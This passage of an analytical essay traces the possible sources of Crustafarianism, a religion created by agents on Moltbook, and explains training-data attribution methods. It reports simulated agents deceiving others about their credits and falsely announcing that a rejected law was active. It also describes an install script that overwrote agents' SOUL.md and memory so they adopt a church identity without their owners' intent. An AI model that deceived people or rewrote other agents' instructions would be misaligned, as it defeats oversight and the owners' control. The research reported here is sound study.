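kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38
```

This is weak agreement, although 80% sounds high. With a kappa that low, the features need clearer definitions before anyone relies on the scores.

### Crustafarianism, feature by feature

The table applies the second and third steps to the Church of Molt. The older examples come from general knowledge of religion, without a systematic search or blind coding, so they still need to be tested.

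| Feature | Older example | Likeness |
|---|---|---|
| The Claw reaches out of the abyss and teaches molting | Oannes, part fish and part man, comes out of the sea and teaches people writing and crafts, in the Babylonian history by Berossus (third century BC) | Fairly specific |
| Shedding a shell as self-improvement | A widely shared talk on stress by the rabbi Abraham Twerski, who died in 2021, about lobsters that must shed a tight shell to grow | Same animal and nearly the same lesson |
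| Five tenets | The Pentabarf, the five commandments of Discordianism, a parody religion from the 1960s | Weak, since short numbered lists are common |
| Offices for the first 64 to join | The Letters of the Living, the first eighteen disciples of the Báb, who founded a religion in Persia in 1844 | Same rule, different number |
| Prophets may add verses | The Doctrine and Covenants, a Latter-day Saint scripture that church leaders have enlarged several times | Fairly specific |
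| The heartbeat as prayer | *The Way of a Pilgrim*, a nineteenth-century Russian book whose narrator's heart repeats a prayer with every beat | Same image, different meaning |

These features are not independent. Once OpenClaw had supplied a lobster, a sea story and a lesson about molting were obvious choices, so the resemblance to Oannes may be a coincidence. Twerski's talk is a better candidate for a source because it draws the same moral from the same animal.

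The rule about the 64 prophets more likely comes from outside religion. Websites and cryptocurrency projects often give special status to their first users, and programmers use powers of two, such as 64, for limits. Comparing the rule only with religious examples would miss these parallels and make the Báb's disciples look like the source.

The heartbeat has two possible sources. Prayer at fixed hours serves the same function as OpenClaw's timer, while the Russian pilgrim's prayer uses the image of a heartbeat. Coders would choose different sources depending on whether they compared function or imagery, so their instructions have to specify which one counts.

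The features Crustafarianism lacks are also informative. New Humanist found "many pillars of best practice" in it but no real moral code, and suggested it was closer to Tony Robbins, the American motivational speaker, than to the Bible. It noted that nearly all religions maintain a relationship with the dead, which Crustafarianism seems to lack. Both points fit a source in self-help writing, as does Twerski's lobster.

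Having two candidates for founder and two official sets of tenets is not enough to add schism to the list. A schism needs two bodies of members, at least one of which rejects the other's authority. Different versions of a text can exist without that, and most religions revise their texts early on.

"Context is Consciousness" and the refusal "to die by truncation" have no obvious religious model. The idea that the self depends on memory is old, however. In the 1690s the philosopher John Locke argued that a person's identity reaches only as far back as their consciousness of past actions. His account has nothing like a fixed limit on how much text a mind can hold, or a believer who can edit the file that contains its memories.

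Lewis describes a similar mixture in Moltspeak, a language that an agent called void_watcher posted in January 2026. The language combines an old grammatical device with categories that come from the agents' software. Its verb for "know" changes form according to the source of the knowledge, as verbs do in Quechua and many other human languages. One form means "I know this from training", and a separate marker shows that a word refers to something early in the context window, where it may already be compressed.

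Older writing about AI might still contain these ideas. Reid notes in *The emergent societal implications of AI agent swarms* that the agents' models have learned from decades of science fiction about AI. So before anyone calls the tenets about context new, the search should include stories about robots that fear a memory wipe and forum posts about chatbots that forget.

### When does a new combination have a precedent?

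If one old part were enough to show that a whole creed had a precedent, almost nothing would count as new. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested a similar rule, which rejected a proposal if earlier work appeared to cover any of its central claims. The rule caught all 380 disguised papers, but it also rejected 56.8% of 400 ideas that had no match in the collection and that later papers partly carried out. The full version of ClaimNov, which considers all the claims together, rejected 1.5% of these ideas and accepted 91 of the 100 new proposals into which one old idea had been inserted.

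A more workable rule is that a combination has a precedent when a single older work joins the same parts in the same way. A hypothetical 2015 story about robots who regard memory loss as death and survive by discarding their worn-out bodies would be a precedent for the central idea of Crustafarianism, even without a lobster or a prophet, because its parts are related in the same way. An encyclopedia with separate entries on lobsters, the Báb and computer memory would contain more of the parts but would not be a precedent.

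Between these extremes are creeds that join two or three older works, which would score 4 on Gupta and Pruthi's scale. To report them honestly, a researcher gives a source for each part and states that no single source for the whole has been found. The finished text may not show how its writer put it together. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues that in scientific writing, the user of a model whose training data is hidden cannot reliably tell a synthesis from a paraphrase of one source.

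Such findings concern the history of an idea and seldom have legal consequences. *Black Box Absorption* (2025) explains that copyright in the United States protects the expression of an idea, but not ideas, systems or methods themselves.

### Did Moltbook have governments?

Before comparing a government with older ones, a researcher has to establish what there is to compare. Zhang and colleagues concluded that Moltbook's agents developed the social institutions of human societies in three to five days. They searched all posts and comments for keywords and counted 99,952 mentions of governance (about one for every five posts or comments), 99,379 of the economy and 19,988 of religion.

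Keyword counts show what agents wrote about, so a post that mocks the idea of a constitution counts the same as a constitution. Repetition can also inflate the total. Zhang and colleagues found one operation that posted the same message for minting a cryptocurrency 2,411 times under 136 names. If the study's economic keywords included "token" or "mint", each copy would have counted as evidence of an economy.

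Their other results are evidence against working institutions. Only 4.1% of the pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions. In a different sample, Price and colleagues found that the median account was active for less than two and a half minutes, and that 68.6% of submolts had only one agent posting in them. An agent alone in a submolt can publish a constitution, but it can't hold an election or enforce a law against anyone.

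In a comment dated 2 February 2026, Reid cites the "Claw Republic", the "King of Moltbook" and the "Molt Magna Carta" as signs that the agents' social structures were genuinely emergent. Reid doesn't quote the charter or mention any decision by the republic or the king. The site was five days old and already had both a republic and a king, which suggests that agents were trying out titles. Better evidence would be a decision that bound an agent who had voted against it, or an office that passed from one holder to another.

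The name "Molt Magna Carta" has a precedent in the charter of 1215, in which King John of England accepted limits on royal power under pressure from rebel barons. That charter let 25 barons enforce the limits. To borrow its structure, the agents' version would need a ruler with power to give up, opponents strong enough to demand limits on it, and some means of enforcing them. If it is only a list of rights, it borrows the name but not the structure.

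### Emergence AI's towns

The sources of an institution are easier to identify when there is a record of what its founders read. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns, each with ten agents, that the company Emergence AI ran for 15 days. One town ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one on Grok 4.1 Fast, one on Gemini 3 Flash and one on GPT-5-mini, and the fifth used a mixture of models. All five started with the same roles, a town hall, a voting rule that required 70% approval, and a constitution of five articles.

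Agents in the Claude town passed twelve measures on the first day. Two of them have close precedents in Article 3 of the opening constitution:

| Opening constitution | Agents' measure |
|---|---|
| "stagnation is a breach of the Social Contract" | "Inaction Tax: Redistributing Credits from Stagnant Agents" |
| No claim of discovery counts without "a verifiable artifact or a repeatable demonstration" | "Falsifiability Standard: All Public Research Claims Must Be Testable" |

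A search of training data would have found older sources for both, such as Karl Popper's philosophy of science for the second. The word "falsifiability", which does not appear in the five articles, may well come from Popper, but the agents' instructions already required proof. A third measure, which gave agents trust scores, has no clear model in the articles, so it would be a better subject for a wider search.

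The towns used the opening text very differently, so it does not fully explain the results. The Claude town added 32 articles, the mixed town 15 and the Gemini town 12, while the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns added none before all their agents died. These figures come from one run of each town, though the general pattern was the same in repeated runs. There was also little debate in the Claude town, where 98% of the 332 votes were in favour. Emergence AI's announcement, *Emergence World*, calls this a "rubber-stamp dynamic".

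Because the company logged every action, Akkil and colleagues could also compare what agents announced with what had happened. All the towns had a rule against deception, yet the researchers confirmed 18 messages in the Claude town in which agents begged for credits while hiding their own. In the mixed town, an agent called Flora announced that "Article 15 is ACTIVE" although voters had rejected it. Someone who had only the town's public posts, which are all that outsiders have for the Claw Republic, could have recorded Article 15 as law.

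## Can a training text be shown to have shaped the output?

Emergence AI gave its agents the constitution that their measures echoed, so anyone can see what the agents had read. No such record exists for a tenet that comes from pretraining. Even if an older version of the tenet appears among the trillions of tokens the model processed, the model might have written the same words without it.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds texts that support an output, from contributive attribution, which estimates how training data shaped a model's behaviour. All the searches described so far are corroborative. Contributive attribution, which most researchers call training-data attribution, concerns what the model would have done if it had not been trained on a given text.

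### The effect of removing one text

The direct test, called leave-one-out, is to train the model once with the text and once without it, then compare the probabilities that the two versions give to the tenet. Testing every text this way would take one extra training run per text, and the training corpora of large models contain billions of documents.

Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, derive the formula in four steps:

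1. Give one training text, z, slightly more weight than the others.
2. After complete training, the model's weights sit at the point where the average penalty is lowest. The extra emphasis on z moves this point a little, and calculus gives the direction and the distance.
3. The move raises or lowers the penalty on the output under study, q, which could be a tenet.
4. Removing z means reducing its share of the training from 1/n to zero, where n is the number of texts, so scaling the result to that reduction gives an estimate of leave-one-out.

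Without the constant factor 1/n, the outcome is:

```
influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)
```

L is the pretraining penalty, which is large when the model gives a text a low probability. ∇L(z) is the gradient of that penalty for the training text, a list showing how much the penalty changes when each weight in the model rises slightly. ∇L(q) is the same list for the tenet, and the raised T means that the two sides are multiplied entry by entry and the products added up. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average penalty curves in every direction. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a push on the weights into a movement, and a small push moves the weights a long way where the penalty curves little. A positive score means that removing z would raise the penalty on the tenet and so make the tenet less likely.

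A toy model with one weight and 100 training texts shows the arithmetic. Let the penalty on each text be half the squared distance between the weight and that text's ideal value. Training then sets the weight to the average of the ideal values, say 3, and the curvature is 1 everywhere. The tenet's ideal value is 5, so its penalty is ½ × (3 − 5)², or 2. One training text has an ideal value of 6:

```
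slope of the tenet's penalty:   3 − 5 = −2
slope of the text's penalty:    3 − 6 = −3
influence:                      (−2) × 1 × (−3) = 6
estimated effect of removal:    6 ÷ 100 = 0.06
```

Actually removing the text changes the weight to 294 ÷ 99, about 2.97, and raises the tenet's penalty from 2 to 2.061, so the estimate is almost exact. A text with an ideal value of 1 has an influence of −4, so removing it would make the tenet slightly more likely.

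### Why nobody can compute it exactly

H has one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with eight billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries and be too large to store, let alone invert. The gradients are also a problem, since each training text has its own list of eight billion slopes.

The assumptions behind the toy example also fail for language models. Developers usually stop training before the penalty reaches its lowest point, and in some directions the penalty is flat or curves downwards, so H has no usable inverse. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the standard repairs move the estimate away from leave-one-out. Leave-one-out is itself unstable, because repeating the training run in a different random order can change the result by more than removing one text does.

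The practical methods compress each gradient by multiplying it with a random matrix, which roughly preserves the angles between gradients. Most then scale the gradients to the same length, so that long or unusual texts don't dominate. After this step the score is a cosine similarity, as in semantic retrieval, but between gradients instead of embeddings. The methods differ mainly in how they replace H:

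| Method | Replacement for H | Work before scoring |
|---|---|---|
| GradSim | Nothing: it treats every direction as equally curved | None |
| TrackStar | A table of how the compressed gradients vary together, for both training texts and queries | One pass over the training data |
| K-FAC | Two small tables for each layer of the network, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs | One pass over the training data |

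A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its own part of H has a trillion entries. K-FAC replaces these with the two small tables, which together have two million. To do this, it assumes that inputs and output gradients vary independently and that layers don't interact. EK-FAC adds one more correction and one more pass over the data.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces TrackStar, which includes the queries' own gradients so that it can discount whatever all the queries have in common. Without this, if every query had the form "X is sacred", texts with that wording would score high for all of them.

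These methods require the model's weights, which are used to compute the gradients, as well as the training texts. A phrase search requires only the texts and far less computing. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 GPU hours on models much smaller than those that agents run on. The TrackStar index for a corpus of 160 billion tokens takes 87 terabytes, and at the same rate an index for OLMo 2 32B's 4.6 trillion training tokens would take about 2.5 petabytes.

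### Do the highest scores go to the supporting texts?

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply the method to language models with at least 810 million weights. It used EK-FAC on four models, the largest with 52 billion weights. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the examples they read suggested that surface features affected the scores more than meaning did. Grosse and colleagues warned that they had studied pretrained models, so the scores can help show which responses were in a model's initial repertoire, but not why a finished assistant chose one of them.

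Chang and colleagues ran a much larger test. They pretrained a model with eight billion weights on C4, a web corpus of 365 million passages, and scored every passage for each of 5,415 facts, such as the country in which a college is located. Another model judged whether the top-scoring passages stated the fact. To measure whether the passages affected the pretrained model, the researchers trained it for one more step on a passage and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer.

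| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Embeddings | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25, which only compares words, was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a given fact, but the passages TrackStar found had more than twice the effect on the model. In a smaller test on Wikipedia, even sentences known to state the fact had less effect than the passages TrackStar found.

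Many influential passages supported an answer without stating the fact in question. For a question about a person's native language, the top passage said the person was born in Amsterdam, which makes "Dutch" a good guess. Others mentioned the answer often, which raises its probability in general. Some were irrelevant, such as a page about a comics podcast that ranked first for the city where Cadillac was founded. Influential passages and passages that state the fact overlapped more as the models grew, so the gap may be narrower in today's much larger models.

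The training text that most influenced "Memory is Sacred" might likewise be a list of things that various peoples hold sacred. The list would have helped cause the output, but it would be a poor precedent for it because it doesn't mention memory.

Chang and colleagues' facts suited BM25 because the supporting passages share names with the queries. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) removed this advantage by changing names in the supporting documents, for example from Microsoft to Google. This reversed the order, and gradient similarity beat BM25. Depending on the model, BM25 put 24% to 31% of the supporting documents in its top 50, while gradient similarity put 49% to 63% there. On the largest model, a simple comparison of internal representations, without gradients, did almost exactly as well as gradient similarity (62.5% against 62.6%).

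In the same benchmark, Jiao and colleagues hid a few unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and tested whether each method could find them. Performance dropped sharply when the harmless examples included refusals of dangerous requests, because these resemble unsafe texts in style. This weakness matters for creeds, since a creed and its parody, or a sermon and an atheist's reply to it, can also be similar in style but differ in meaning.

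*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) traces reasoning, as opposed to recall, to texts that demonstrate how to do something. Sindlinger and colleagues report that, for factual questions, the supporting documents were among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases, in models with 7 and 35 billion weights. A new tenet is more like a solved problem than a recalled fact. If a model has learned how people write commandments, the texts behind a tenet could be thousands of lists of commandments, none of which contains its idea.

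### Why famous texts can score low

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated why these results conflict. They taught a four-billion-parameter Qwen model invented facts, such as that a newly named function always returns a certain value, so that only their own documents could have been the source. Then they changed one condition at a time.

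TRAK, a method related to TrackStar, recovered about 90% of the right documents when there was one document per fact, but less than 10% when there were 50 differently worded documents per fact. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45% with the same change. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the questions reduced TRAK's score almost to zero, but BM25 still scored well because the invented names appeared in both the question and the right documents.

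Part of the explanation is that the evidence sits in a few tokens of a document and standard scores average over all of them. Another part is in the penalty itself. If p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, then:

```
gradient of the usual penalty = (1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds penalty
```

The log-odds penalty is −log[p ÷ (1 − p)]. When p is 0.99, the usual gradient is only 1% of the log-odds gradient, so a token the model has learned thoroughly almost disappears from the score. Yu and colleagues used the log-odds version and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test, the share of correct documents recovered by a simple gradient method rose from 1% to 100%. They also tried the log-odds penalty on an older benchmark of real facts, where they removed the top-ranked texts and retrained. With TRAK, accuracy then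 fell by 40% instead of 8%, so the new scores had picked out texts that mattered more.

Both problems would be worst for a well-known precedent. The opening of John's Gospel appears many times in any web corpus, and a large model gives "Word" a probability close to 1 after "In the beginning was the". The verse on the ClawHub page plainly adapts that line, yet a standard influence score could rank the Gospel below an obscure page that the model has barely learned. Leave-one-out would also go wrong, because removing one copy of the Gospel leaves all the others. For any text that exists in many copies, the useful test is to remove all the copies together.

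### Models trained with and without a property

In all these tests on real pretraining data, nobody had checked whether the model would have failed without the supposedly relevant texts. Sindlinger and colleagues built this check into their experiment. They chose a property, sorted every training sentence by whether it had that property, and trained two models from the same starting point, one on all the data and one without the sentences that had the property. If only the first model showed the behaviour, the behaviour must have come from the removed sentences, and influence scores should be high for those sentences.

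The models had the architecture of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Four of the properties were grammatical rules. The researchers tested each with pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they obey the rule, and a model passed if it gave the correct sentence the higher probability. The other properties were facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. To pass, a model had to rank the right answer first in three phrasings.

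The models in the table below were trained on 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of freely licensed text, except those in the last row, which were trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. For test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, the last column gives the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that had the property, using the best of the three influence methods.

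| Property | Accuracy with all data | Accuracy without the property | Top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | up to 86% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | up to 30% |
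| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | up to 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | up to 26% |

Guessing gives 50% on the grammar pairs and close to zero on the facts. In the row on "himself", removing the sentences reduced the model to guessing, so its ability clearly depended on them, yet at most three of the ten sentences the influence methods ranked highest came from that group. BM25 found them every time because it could search for the word "himself". It matched the best influence method on the questions and did worse on everything else in the table.

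K-FAC was the best method on all four grammatical properties, TrackStar was best on facts, and GradSim was the weakest throughout.

Many of the other top-ranked sentences were relevant more loosely. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten contained only one of the two names, and 19% contained both. Another weakness was that scaling all gradients to the same length favours very short texts. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

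The researchers got these rankings by subtracting each text's influence on the wrong sentence from its influence on the right one. For "himself" and "anymore", scoring the right sentence alone did not work well enough. A search for the sources of a tenet would therefore need a rival sentence, such as "Memory is cheap" for "Memory is Sacred", to separate texts that favour sacredness from texts that are just about memory.

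Filtering had a weak effect on facts. Of the 601 facts with enough support in Common Corpus, the full model recalled only 52 that the filtered model did not. Removal sometimes helped. With fewer mentions of Warsaw in its training data, the model named Prague instead of Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic. The models were small, and the researchers trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may come from random variation in training.

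### Attributing a trait instead of a sentence

A creed is interesting for the attitude it expresses, but its sentences also contain other content, which can badly distort the usual influence score. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on harmful opinions and asked it how to get revenge on someone. The answer recommended a black-market weapon and mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws in passing. Because the score covered every word of the answer, the groups of training texts with the highest influence concerned legal terms, tax relief and food.

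Their alternative uses a direction in the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They find this direction by comparing activations in texts that display a trait with those in texts that don't. The method replaces the tenet's gradient in the influence formula with the gradient of the activation along this direction, so the score now measures how a training text affects the trait. For the question about revenge, the top groups became slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories, and crime.

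Kowal and colleagues tested the scores by retraining. They fine-tuned a model on an equal mix of harmless and harmful examples, then removed the highest-scoring examples and trained again. In all four datasets, removing examples chosen by Concept Influence reduced the model's "evil" score more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. The experiments covered only fine-tuning on small datasets, and the method has yet to be tried on a whole pretraining corpus. Concept Influence takes as long as ordinary influence functions, about 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples. A cruder version that only measures how strongly a text activates the direction took 57 seconds, but it sometimes failed when the training texts were on a different subject from the test questions.

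A researcher could define a direction in a model's activations for "treats memory as holy" and use it to rank texts. Some evidence suggests that a direction from a pretrained model would still apply to the finished assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) followed four traits, evil, flattery, rudeness and humour, through the public checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, which are copies saved during training. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and adding them to the post-trained model's activations still strengthened the trait. Traits that form so early probably come from patterns common across the web, so a single document is unlikely to be the source. Reverence for memory may be rarer and form later, like humour, which had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

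### Removing the precedents and training again

An influence score predicts what removing a text would do, and the prediction can be wrong. Removing the texts and training again is a stronger test. Matlin and colleagues describe work by Coalson and colleagues, who traced toxic language in a small model trained on a billion tokens. Deleting the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Deleting half of the corpus reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The scores did not separate toxic passages from common function words and odd tokens in harmless documents. When the researchers suppressed small groups of tokens instead, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

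Matlin and colleagues also distinguish between removing a document, changing its weight, and replacing part of the training mixture with something else. These interventions can have different effects, so evidence about one doesn't settle the others. Even when removing a text changes the output, the reason may be unclear. If removing every sermon about memory makes a model write fewer sacred slogans, the model may have lost a particular idea or just some of its fluency in religious language.

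Removing a text from the training data without changing the model's behaviour can be just as informative, because models can learn things that no training text shows directly. Linguists have studied this by deleting a construction from a corpus and testing whether the model still accepts it. Sindlinger and colleagues summarise three related studies. Misra and Mahowald removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" and found that models still handled them because related phrases remained. Patil and colleagues filtered a range of constructions out of an 83-million-word Wikipedia corpus and reached a similar conclusion. Oba and colleagues instead added invented words to the training data and found that models learned how to use a word from direct examples but not from indirect ones.

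The disagreement may come from the filtering, since a filter that misses a few examples leaves direct evidence in the training data. A model could produce "Context is Consciousness" with no earlier text that makes the claim, if enough texts link memory to the self and enough others have the form "X is Y". But a paraphrase that the filter missed could have the same result, so a removal experiment is only as reliable as the search for texts to remove.

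### Changing what a model reads about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied how much models read about a whole subject, AI, rather than a single phrase. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data. For one version, they removed all documents that matched a list of AI-related terms, which covered research, news and fictional machines such as HAL 9000. This filter removed 9.3% of the first corpus. For two other versions, they kept everything and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly in one version and well in the other.

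The team then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios in which an AI assistant could choose a safe action or a self-serving one. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the scenarios drawn from articles, but not those drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the self-serving action before any post-training:

| Pretraining data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
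|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI texts removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Training on text about AI clearly affected how the models behaved as AI. In the last row, good examples also changed the answers to scenarios that none of the added documents covered. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the self-serving action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the good examples.

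The effect of the bad examples was less stable. They raised the rate on article scenarios before post-training, but after it the model trained on them had a lower rate than the unfiltered one. Each model took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors, so the team trained only one of each and can't say how much two runs on the same data would differ. The tests also used two-way choices, which differ greatly from the free writing that produces creeds.

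Tice and colleagues have published the models, so a researcher could easily have the unfiltered and filtered versions each write 1,000 creeds from the same opening line, for example "We, the artificial minds, hold these five things sacred". Suppose that 60 of the unfiltered model's creeds treat the loss of memory as death and only 20 of the filtered model's do. Chance would rarely produce such a gap, so human writing about AI would be a likely source of the theme. Equal numbers would suggest that the models can produce it from writing about human memory and death. The filter removed research papers and science fiction together, so a difference could not show which of them mattered.

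### Tracing "Memory is Sacred" in an open model

The Olmo 3 models suit a full test, since their weights, training data and checkpoints are public. No one has tried these methods on slogans, and a three-word tenet gives them little to work with, so each step needs a control:

1. Have the model write many creeds from a short neutral prompt. Nothing else should be in the context, because an agent that has just read the tenet can simply repeat it. Record how often a tenet about sacred memory appears, and also the probability the model gives to the exact words.
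2. Choose rival sentences with the same form, such as "Memory is cheap" and "Water is sacred".
3. Collect candidate texts with exact, soft and semantic searches. Add several million random passages, as Sindlinger and colleagues did, and some decoys that call other things sacred.
4. Score everything with K-FAC and TrackStar, using the log-odds penalty, and subtract the scores for the rival sentences. If the texts about memory score no higher than the decoys, the model probably owes the tenet to the general habit of calling things sacred.
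5. Train the finished model for one step on each top-ranked text, and compare the change in the tenet's probability with the change after a random text of equal length.
6. Remove all the texts about sacred memory, including copies and paraphrases, and train again. Train a second model without an equal number of other religious texts, so that a general loss of religious language doesn't look like the loss of this idea.

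Steps 1 to 5 take much less computing than step 6. Three full runs of the size that Tice and colleagues used, one with all the data and one for each of the two removals, would take about 60,000 processor-hours and produce models with fewer weights than many in daily use. Resuming training from a late public checkpoint, with and without the texts, takes less computing. However, it shows only what the texts contribute near the end of training, because the model has already learned from everything before the checkpoint.

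Suppose the tenet appears in 40 of 1,000 creeds from the full model, 38 from the model trained without other religious texts, and 8 from the model trained without the texts about sacred memory. That would be strong evidence that the texts about sacred memory are a source of the tenet in the full model. If all three models produced it about 40 times, those texts would still be precedents, but the model could produce the tenet without them.

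## Could the doctrine have come from instructions, other agents or later training?

The test proposed for an open model starts with an empty context, but agents on Moltbook never write under those conditions. They have their owners' instructions, their own files and other agents' posts in their context, and their models have been through post-training as well as pretraining. A phrase can come from any of these places, and each has its own record:

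| Possible source | Record to search | Who can search it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | Prompts and the agent's SOUL.md file | The owner |
| The agent software | Default files and documentation, with their revision history | Anyone |
| The platform | Moltbook's instruction file, SKILL.md | Anyone who has a copy from the right date |
| The agent's memory | MEMORY.md and similar files | The owner |
| Other agents | Archives of posts and comments | Anyone |
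| Post-training | Sample answers and the rules for scoring outputs | The developer, or anyone if the model is fully open |

It makes sense to start with the records closest to the moment of writing. If "Memory is Sacred" was already in an agent's files when the agent posted the phrase, the agent only had to copy it. An older web page could then explain, at most, how the phrase got into the files.

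### The lobster lore in the software's documentation

OpenClaw's documentation includes *The Lore of CLAWDBOT* (2026), a page of jokes and backstory about its lobster mascot. A version dated 4 January, 25 days older than the church, lists the mascot's identity and memory files under the heading "Sacred Texts", followed by a six-line "Lobster's Creed".

That version of the creed doesn't mention molting. Its fifth line is a reminder about programming syntax. In the documentation of Moltbot, as the software was called from 27 to 30 January, the fifth line reads "I shall always remember that molting is growth". The church opened on 29 January, so this line is at most about two days older than the church and could be slightly newer. The current page, from OpenClaw, adds "New shell, same lobster soul", which resembles RenBot's "the shell is mutable". But that addition refers to the renaming of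 30 January, so it came too late to be a source for the founding post.

An agent would not normally have read the lore page. Its header says to read it when writing documentation that refers to the lore. SOUL.md, however, loads at every activation, and the default text that OpenClaw supplies for it is close to several tenets in meaning:

| Tenet | Closest match in the software's files |
|---|---|
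| Memory is Sacred | Memory files listed as "Sacred Texts" (lore page) |
| The Soul is Mutable | "This file is yours to evolve" (SOUL.md) |
| Serve Without Subservience | "Not a corporate drone. Not a sycophant." (SOUL.md) |
| The Heartbeat is Prayer | The name of the file HEARTBEAT.md |
| Context is Consciousness | "These files are your memory", and "They're how you persist" (SOUL.md) |

None of these is a precedent for a tenet's wording, but the first three and the last each share part of a tenet's idea. The match for "Serve Without Subservience" is useful because that tenet names no part of the software. Documentation changes often, so the revision history would have to confirm that the SOUL.md text was in place by 29 January. If it was, these files are better candidates for the source than any sermon, because an agent with the default file had read it minutes before posting.

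### How Crustafarianism spread

*The Moltbook Illusion* dates the first Crustafarian post to 20:40 UTC on 29 January. The post announced that the Church of Molt was open and that 63 prophet seats remained, so the founder had presumably taken one of the 64.

Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for signs that agents were passing ideas like this to one another. They started with 1.4 million Moltbook posts from before 18 March and removed spam for one cryptocurrency token, which halved the number. They used keywords such as "you must share" to pick out about 35,000 candidates, and a language model narrowed these to about 2,000 posts by about 400 authors. To find related posts, they searched for shared links and names, identical runs of ten tokens, and similar embeddings. They used the same methods as a search for precedents, but compared agents' posts with one another instead of with training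 data.

In almost every group of related posts, one agent or a handful wrote nearly everything, and the others stopped soon after the main posters did. One such campaign asked agents to post in a submolt called askmoltys and to copy the invitation into all their future posts. Seven accounts, posting at matching intervals, produced most of the traffic. Crustafarianism was the only exception. One agent still wrote most of the posts, but other agents contributed more than in the other groups and kept posting a little longer than the main poster did.

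The church's installation command probably helped spread its doctrine. Papadopoulos and colleagues report that running it overwrote an agent's SOUL.md and memory with versions containing the church's gospel. ClawHub's *Church of Molt*, a page with a security scan of the add-on, uses the milder words "modify" and "append", so some versions may have added text without deleting any. According to the scan, later sessions may adopt the church's identity even if the owner never intended this, and the script submits a name and a verse to the church's website. Most of the scripture's 1,200 verses may therefore have been submitted as part of joining, which required no further interest in the religion.

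Other experiments by the same team suggest that changing SOUL.md matters more than preaching. Agents passed on messages that asked for an action, such as creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency. Agents that had stored the message in SOUL.md infected the next agent in 55% of cases, compared with 17% for agents that had stored it in another file. Agents often ignored the other files when they woke up. In a private copy of Moltbook, messages that spread only through posts died out. Messages spread moderately only with one model, Gemini 3 Flash, and an installation script that overwrote SOUL.md.

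The church's command doesn't seem to have made agents recruit others, since fewer than ten posts containing the installation instructions came from agents other than the main poster. People may have spread the religion further, since it was also popular on the ordinary internet and an owner could read about the church and tell an agent to join. The later ClawHub page requires an operator's explicit approval before an agent runs the script or shares the command with other agents.

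Members' later posts are poor evidence of what their models learned in training, because an agent with the creed in SOUL.md reads it every time it wakes up. The founder's first posts and those of agents that had not joined are the ones worth comparing with a training corpus.

### People behind the accounts

The evidence that a person prompted the founding post is that its author posted at irregular intervals. Heartbeats on Moltbook are usually at least four hours apart, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals. *The Moltbook Illusion* measures this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, while gaps of 0.5, 1, 14 and 0.5 hours, which have the same average, give 1.44. The study treats values below 0.5 as signs of an autonomous agent and values above 1 as signs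 of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were below 0.5 and 54.8% were above 1.

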